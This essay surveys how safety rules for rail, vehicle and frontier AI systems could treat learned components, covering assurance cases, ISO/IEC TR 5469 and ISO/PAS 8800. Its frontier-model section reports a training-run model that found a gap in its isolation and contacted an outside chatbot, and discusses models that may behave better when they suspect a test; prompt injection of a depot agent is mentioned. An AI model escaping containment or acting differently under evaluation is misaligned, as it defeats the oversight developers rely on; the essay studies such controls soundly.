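In ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, Adler and Klaes considered and decided against what might be a simpler solution, extending the tables that rail and machinery standards already use. A committee could add rows for data collection and training, and grade the techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL).

They argue that a new table should be as effective as the old one at the same SIL, but that nobody has stated how effective the old one is. The committee would therefore have no standard to meet. If it used the failure rates that SILs set for hardware, ordinary learned classifiers would fall far short at the highest SIL.

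They also point out that tables rest on an argument nobody has written down. An auditor can check that a developer used every required technique, but not why those techniques make this machine safe. The committee may have assumed that safety functions are simple, like an emergency stop. That assumption doesn't hold for a robot that swerves around people, but its developer could complete the table without anyone noticing.

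Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with a standard structure for an assurance case. The developer first shows that conventional software couldn't reasonably do the job, then shows that the design limits the harm from the learned model's mistakes. For each model, the developer argues that the chance of a dangerous failure is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a numerical target. The first step is a technique-based requirement inside a hazard-based method, because a team that chose hand-written code would not have to justify avoiding machine learning.

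ExamAI put the proposal to a workshop of experts from industry, accident insurers, and work-safety and standards bodies. The discussion raised several problems:

- Two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. There were guides to assessing a case, but no agreed criteria for accepting one, much as with the FAA's Overarching Properties.
- A manufacturer's argument depends on its suppliers' arguments, which suppliers may want to keep secret. For example, an infrared camera detects workers only if their clothes let enough heat through, so the factory may need to restrict what they wear.
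- Checklists take less thought, so they can be quicker and cheaper.
- People with a deep knowledge of both safety and data science are extremely rare.

Adler and Klaes still favoured assurance cases, but recommended trying them in experimental projects and funding work on standards and guidance. They didn't claim the method was ready for every notified body to use.

### One set of brakes, assured twice

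Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid compared assurance cases with prescriptive certification in a 2013 paper. They described how a developer would use each method to assure the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. With an assurance case, the developer starts from the brakes' hazards and argues what evidence is needed. Under the prescriptive guidelines for aircraft software, the developer meets a list of objectives that a committee chose in advance.

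They concluded that the two methods, which many debates treat as rivals, complement each other. A standard records what engineers have learned from earlier projects and sets the same minimum for everyone. In an explicit argument, the developer explains why the resulting evidence is enough for these particular brakes, which is useful even when the developer has followed the standard.

The comparison is limited evidence for assurance cases. All four researchers worked at York, a centre of research on safety arguments. They analysed one example on paper and didn't measure which method would produce safer brakes.

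### The Nimrod's safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The contractor, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only a year or two earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise to confirm it. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

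Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks this kind of failure is built into the method. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does. The risk is probably greatest when a company has already spent heavily on a product and needs only the safety case to launch it.

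There is also little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. A 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed over 50 sources and interviewed practitioners about their claimed benefits. Interviews can show that engineers find the method useful, but not that it prevents accidents. An assessor also cannot calculate how far to trust an argument. Adler and Klaes cite a study of proposed formulas that found "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

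The assessor therefore needs skilled judgement. SMIRK's case needed 34 documents for one pedestrian on an empty road. A car that drives itself through a city would need far more, and the regulator's staff would have to find the mistakes in an argument written by people who know the product much better than they do. A committee that writes a table does the hard thinking once, but under a hazard-based rule much of it has to be repeated for every product.

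Defenders have fairly good answers to most of this. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have them written mainly in-house by people who know the equipment, and rename them "risk cases". Confirmation bias is a reason to pay other people to attack the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby, who would guard learned components with simpler ones, also want developers to record reviewers' doubts and their own answers. On the lack of evidence, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard support for the practices in prescriptive standards either. That makes the two methods even on this point, but it isn't a reason to switch.

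The objection about the demand on regulators is harder to answer. Standard argument structures such as AMLAS make safety cases easier to write and compare, but an assessor who only checks that each part is present is using a checklist again. Rail has long allowed explicit risk analysis under Regulation 402/2013, and that analysis depends on specialist assessors, whom few agencies outside industries like rail have.

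### Safety cases for frontier models

It is much harder to make a safety case for the most capable general-purpose models than for a pedestrian detector. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three main reasons. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with, so they argue that it is no worse than what people use now. And a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed it.

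Developers are moving towards safety cases anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

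On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the controls that such a case would have to rely on, from training to release. The details appear in a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet count on the model's training to prevent harm. During staff use, the model has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so its behaviour matters more. After release, OpenAI also has to consider customers who want to misuse the model.

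This approach is hazard-based because the same model needs different safeguards in different settings. It also gives the company claims that it can check against events. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. If OpenAI had claimed that monitoring would contain such a model, this incident would have shown that detection worked but the response was too slow. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

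Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure as a safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) makes eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed). Another is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this second claim, but each alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

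Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, but some of these may fail for the same reason. One relies on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. If models behave better whenever they suspect a test, both arguments are weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and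 weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. The argument matters because a safety case also has to support decisions about later models. An argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, and the developer then needs the other arguments to be sound. A regulator who looked only at the "low risk" verdict would have missed the weaknesses in the argument.

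In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed result on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw extensive non-public data for this review, but for its October review it had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions, but an aircraft maker has no such veto over its regulator.

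## Can one rule use both technique and function?

Hazard-based rules need skilled assessors, who are scarce. A rule-maker could make the assessors' job easier by deciding in advance what evidence suits each kind of software. The danger would still determine how convincing that evidence must be. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, is the main international attempt to consider technique and use together. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

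### Six usage levels and three classes

Engineers who follow TR 5469 classify each AI component in two ways. The usage level describes how the component affects a safety function, which is a function meant to keep equipment in a safe state or return it to one:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network that clears a level crossing for trains |
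| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network that warns when the crossing's radar is wearing out |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes a braking routine |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that can't decide automatically | A language model that writes the radar-wear warning |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Software that helps drivers brake earlier, so the emergency brake acts less often |
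| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A passenger counter on its own computer |

The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the component is safe. The component is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards aren't enough but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. It is in Class III if existing standards don't fit the technology and nobody knows adequate extra methods.

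Together, the levels and classes form a grid, shown here with an example in each cell:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels A1 to C** | Apply existing standards (a rule engine with ten yes-or-no facts) | Apply existing standards and add requirements for what they miss (the alert for "No Entry" signs) | No adequate methods known at publication (a camera network that must meet SIL 4 alone) |
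| **Level D** | Apply existing standards (a rule engine that plans cleaning shifts) | Apply existing standards (a network that counts passengers) | Apply existing standards (a chatbot that answers passengers' questions) |

At Level D the class doesn't matter, because engineers only have to show that the AI can't interfere with the safety function, and they already know how to do that. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

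At every level from A1 to C, the grid's recommendation for Class II is to find an "appropriate set of requirements". The developer has to work out that set from existing standards and from TR 5469's chapters on testing, monitoring and design. Neither the level nor the class measures how bad an accident would be. A Level A1 component could belong to a SIL 1 function or a SIL 4 one, so somebody still has to analyse the hazard.

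The grid is stricter about development tools than the rail and aviation tool rules, which allow almost any tool if developers check its output fully. A large language model that writes braking code seems to fall into Class III at Level B1, where the grid offers no method. A full check of the output might count as an extra method, which would move the model to Class II. That reading seems more sensible, but the grid doesn't make it clear.

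### How a technique can change class

The classes depend on whether methods exist, so one technique can belong to different classes in different products. Engineers can usually treat a model as Class I if they choose its parameters by hand, and sometimes if they analyse and verify learned parameters afterwards. By this reasoning, a network that reproduces a complete collision-avoidance table, with every entry checked, might be in Class I, while a similar network that reads camera images might be in Class III.

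A single product can also contain components of different classes. The ordinary C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I even when the trained model is Class II or III.

If researchers found a reliable way to verify camera networks, those networks would move out of Class III without anyone amending a list of techniques. CENELEC's "not recommended" grade for AI can't change without such an amendment. But somebody has to judge whether a new method is good enough, and a developer and an assessor may well disagree.

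The safety engineer Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says that standard methods mostly work for symbolic AI but not for machine learning, which would put many rule engines in Class I. His main criticism is that TR 5469 doesn't suit adaptive control, in which a network changes the commands that move a vehicle. He reads TR 5469 as describing an AI model that supplies knowledge to a conventional algorithm, which then produces a prediction rather than a command. TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output, so this difference may matter less than he suggests. One of his examples is a NASA experiment in which a network converted an airliner pilot's ordinary control movements into engine thrust and continued to learn during the flight. The grid wouldn't allow that learning in any case, because a network that controls an aircraft's engines isn't at Level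 D.

### A hydrogen leak at Level D

The usage level is open to dispute too. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, small neural networks estimate how fast it is escaping, and a statistical model forecasts where the gas will collect and how certain the forecast is. Operators can use the forecast to act early. A separate conventional system shuts the operation down if the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air.

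The AI seems to fit Level C better than Level D, which Flehmig and colleagues chose because the shutdown works without the AI. They want operators to deal with leaks before the shutdown has to act, and TR 5469's example of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A falsely reassuring forecast could also make the shutdown act more often. If the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, letting twice as many leaks reach it would double its failures.

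At Level D, the developer could use any class of AI. At Level C, the developer would first have to show that the forecaster isn't in Class III.

### What comes after TR 5469

TR 5469 only gives guidance, although Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of accepted practice. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard against AI, and AI that engineers use to design, develop or verify safety functions. DIN, the German standards body, lists it for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so developers would presumably still get their integrity levels from those.

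The specification isn't finished. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026, and Reynolds & Moore, which has an engineer in the working group, warned in June that the content might still change. Kindermann (2025), another engineer working on the rules, described the direction of the work in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He wanted to ask AI developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works, perhaps even for risks too small for SIL 1.

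Car makers already have a specification of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the two existing car standards to AI, building on ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for harm without a malfunction. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards and doesn't single out any AI method or vehicle function. One annex covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which Salay and colleagues measured in 2017.

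*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 apply to different parts of an AI system that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262. The extra requirements therefore attach to the learned part rather than to the whole system.

ISO acknowledges that it can't give detailed requirements for such varied and fast-changing technology, so each developer has to write an assurance argument for its own project. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) found ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concluded that existing standards still don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks. In October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part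 1*, the first in a full series of standards to follow ISO/PAS 8800.

### The layered proposal

ISO/PAS 8800 comes close to what we can call the layered proposal, in which the function or hazard determines how strict the requirements are and the technique determines only the kind of evidence. A regulator could apply it in four steps:

1. Cover every system that performs a listed function or could cause serious harm, however engineers built it.
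2. Set the integrity level from the hazard, using a fixed level for functions that engineers already understand well.
3. Choose the evidence to suit the technique. Hand-written code needs tracing and review, for example, while a trained network needs data records and tests on new inputs.
4. Ask whether the evidence gives as much confidence as the level requires.

TR 5469 supports the last step. It says developers should show that their acceptance criteria for AI are consistent with risk criteria that apply to any technology, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

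The weakness of a combined rule is that nobody has a common measure for different kinds of evidence. Testers can estimate a network's failure rate, but a code review produces no comparable number, so a committee could easily demand more of one technique than of another without intending to.

Technique can also affect the hazard itself. For example, an analyst who didn't know that the depot's maintenance agent used a language model would miss the danger of prompt injection. Analysts therefore need to know the technique before they set the level, but they should raise the level only if the technique adds a way for people to get hurt or makes the harm worse.

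### When no evidence is good enough

Suppose a railway wants to use a neural network to confirm from camera images that a level crossing is clear, with no radar as backup, and the hazard analysis requires SIL 4. Neither code review nor any practical amount of testing can support that level for the network, so under the layered proposal the regulator must refuse approval. The railway could have used hand-written code at SIL 4, so the regulator has in effect banned a technique.

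The draft avionics standard for machine learning rules out learned components above Level C in advance, and that cap is the same for every company. A regulator that refuses only for lack of evidence would set different limits for different companies. If a company ran 100 identical detectors alongside its signallers for a year without a dangerous failure, it could claim with 99% confidence a dangerous failure rate below about 5 per million hours, which is enough for SIL 1. A company that did the same with 3,000 detectors could claim a rate below about 1.8 per 10 million hours, which is enough for SIL 2 and not far from SIL 3.

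A fixed cap still has advantages. Developers learn the limit before they spend years on a product, and assessors don't face pressure to approve something already built. But the cap may outlast its reasons, as the rail standard's old warning about AI fault correction did. A committee could reduce that risk by stating which evidence is missing and making the cap expire unless members vote to renew it.

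Refusing a system can also lead to deaths. Kindermann writes that engineers who use AI in a safety function today would have to defend that choice after an accident, but one day they may have to explain why they didn't use it. If signallers miss one obstacle in 1,000 and the network probably misses one in 5,000, keeping the signallers may be more dangerous than using the network.

A railway could get some of the benefit without making a SIL 4 claim for the network by letting it hold the signal at red but never turn it green. A train would then go only if the signaller also saw a clear crossing. This would help as long as signallers didn't come to rely on the network and look less carefully. TR 5469 warns that human supervision can itself add risk. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

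### Four rules applied to four systems

This comparison uses a simplified version of each design. The technique-based rule covers only products with a learned component. The function-based rule has a fixed list of safety functions, each with its own level, and requires evidence suited to ordinary code. Under the hazard-based rule, each developer analyses its own product and chooses its own evidence. The layered rule follows the four steps above.

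The systems are an interlocking, a metro train with a neural network controlling its speed, the depot assistant that reschedules trains, and the braking program written by a language model. On the metro train, a conventional monitor applies the brakes whenever the train is about to go too fast to stop in time.

| | Technique-based | Function-based | Hazard-based | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written interlocking logic** | Not covered | SIL 4, with evidence that suits it | SIL 4, after repeating a familiar analysis | SIL 4, with tracing, review and perhaps proof |
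| **Learned speed controller with a monitor** | Covered, with full training evidence | SIL 4 for everything, with evidence the network can't supply | SIL 4 for the monitor and less for the network | Same levels, with training evidence to suit the network's lower level |
| **Maintenance agent that uses tools** | Covered, with no change when it gains database access | Probably not on the list | Level depends on what the agent can change | Same level, with checks on permissions and tests of the model |
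| **AI-written braking program** | Not covered | SIL 4, but nobody asks who wrote the tests | SIL 4, if the developer can argue that the checks were independent | SIL 4, with ordinary code evidence and a record of which models wrote and checked it |

The technique-based rule gives the oddest results because it requires the most evidence about a network whose mistakes a monitor can correct, and none about a braking program that could send a train past a red signal. The ordinary software standard would presumably still cover the braking program, so the gap is smaller than it appears in the table, but the AI rule would add nothing to that coverage.

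For the speed controller, the disagreement is about how much credit to give the monitor. With the two-second delay and guaranteed deceleration from the earlier braking example, the train needs 290 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor can calculate this distance without any information about why the network's output was that speed. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a similar principle in car safety, where engineers may give redundant components lower grades if the components are independent and diverse. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a car can still be safe when an AI component fails without warning, if a monitor detects the failure and moves the car to a safe state.

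Even with the monitor, the network can still cause injuries. If it brakes and accelerates abruptly, standing passengers may fall, even when the train always stops before the signal. A hazard analysis should find this. These injuries would probably justify a lower level than a collision would, and it would be practical for a developer to test the network to that level.

The function-based rule fails on the maintenance agent because its list of functions would have to include rescheduling before anyone had thought of connecting an assistant to the fleet database. An analyst who looked at the agent's permissions would see that it could release a train held for repair. If the depot set up the database to block such releases, the remaining harm would mostly be cancelled services, and the agent could have a lower assurance level. The layered rule would also require tests for prompt injection, and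 the depot would have to repeat them whenever the supplier replaced the model.

Hazard-based and layered rules lead to much the same levels for all four systems, but they differ in who chooses the evidence. Under a hazard-based rule, every developer argues for its own choice, while a layered rule gives developers a standard set of evidence for techniques that a committee already understands.

### Cost, enforcement and gaming

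A committee that adopts a layered rule must write a set of standards for each technique and keep it up to date, and the avionics committees have shown how long that can take. Technique-based and function-based rules cost less to apply, but some of that saving is lost if the rules require unnecessary training records or overlook a dangerous agent. Hazard-based rules probably cost the most per product, because each product needs a new argument and somebody able to criticise it.

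Function-based rules are the most predictable for products on the list. A layered rule can be nearly as predictable for an interlocking, where both the level and the evidence are familiar. It is much less predictable for a new technique, because developers may not know until late in the project whether an assessor will accept their methods.

A technique-based rule is fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector can often tell from development records whether engineers trained a model. To enforce a function-based rule, the inspector can compare the product with the rule's list of functions, but may need more evidence than the sales brochure. Layered rules need both checks and a competent review of the hazard analysis, so a small agency might manage them only by using fixed levels for most products.

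Developers can game all four designs. Under a technique-based rule, a developer can run a network in the office and install only a table of its answers. A developer can also benefit from describing the product modestly under a function-based rule, or from submitting an optimistic analysis under a hazard-based rule.

A layered rule gives developers much less reason to hide the technique. Anyone who passed off a network as ordinary code would have to trace every weight to a requirement, which is harder than providing the training records. Developers could instead be tempted to distort the hazard analysis, by claiming too low a level or saying that the AI can't affect the safety function. For the metro train, an assessor should therefore check whether the network and the monitor use the same speed sensor, because one faulty reading could cause errors in both.
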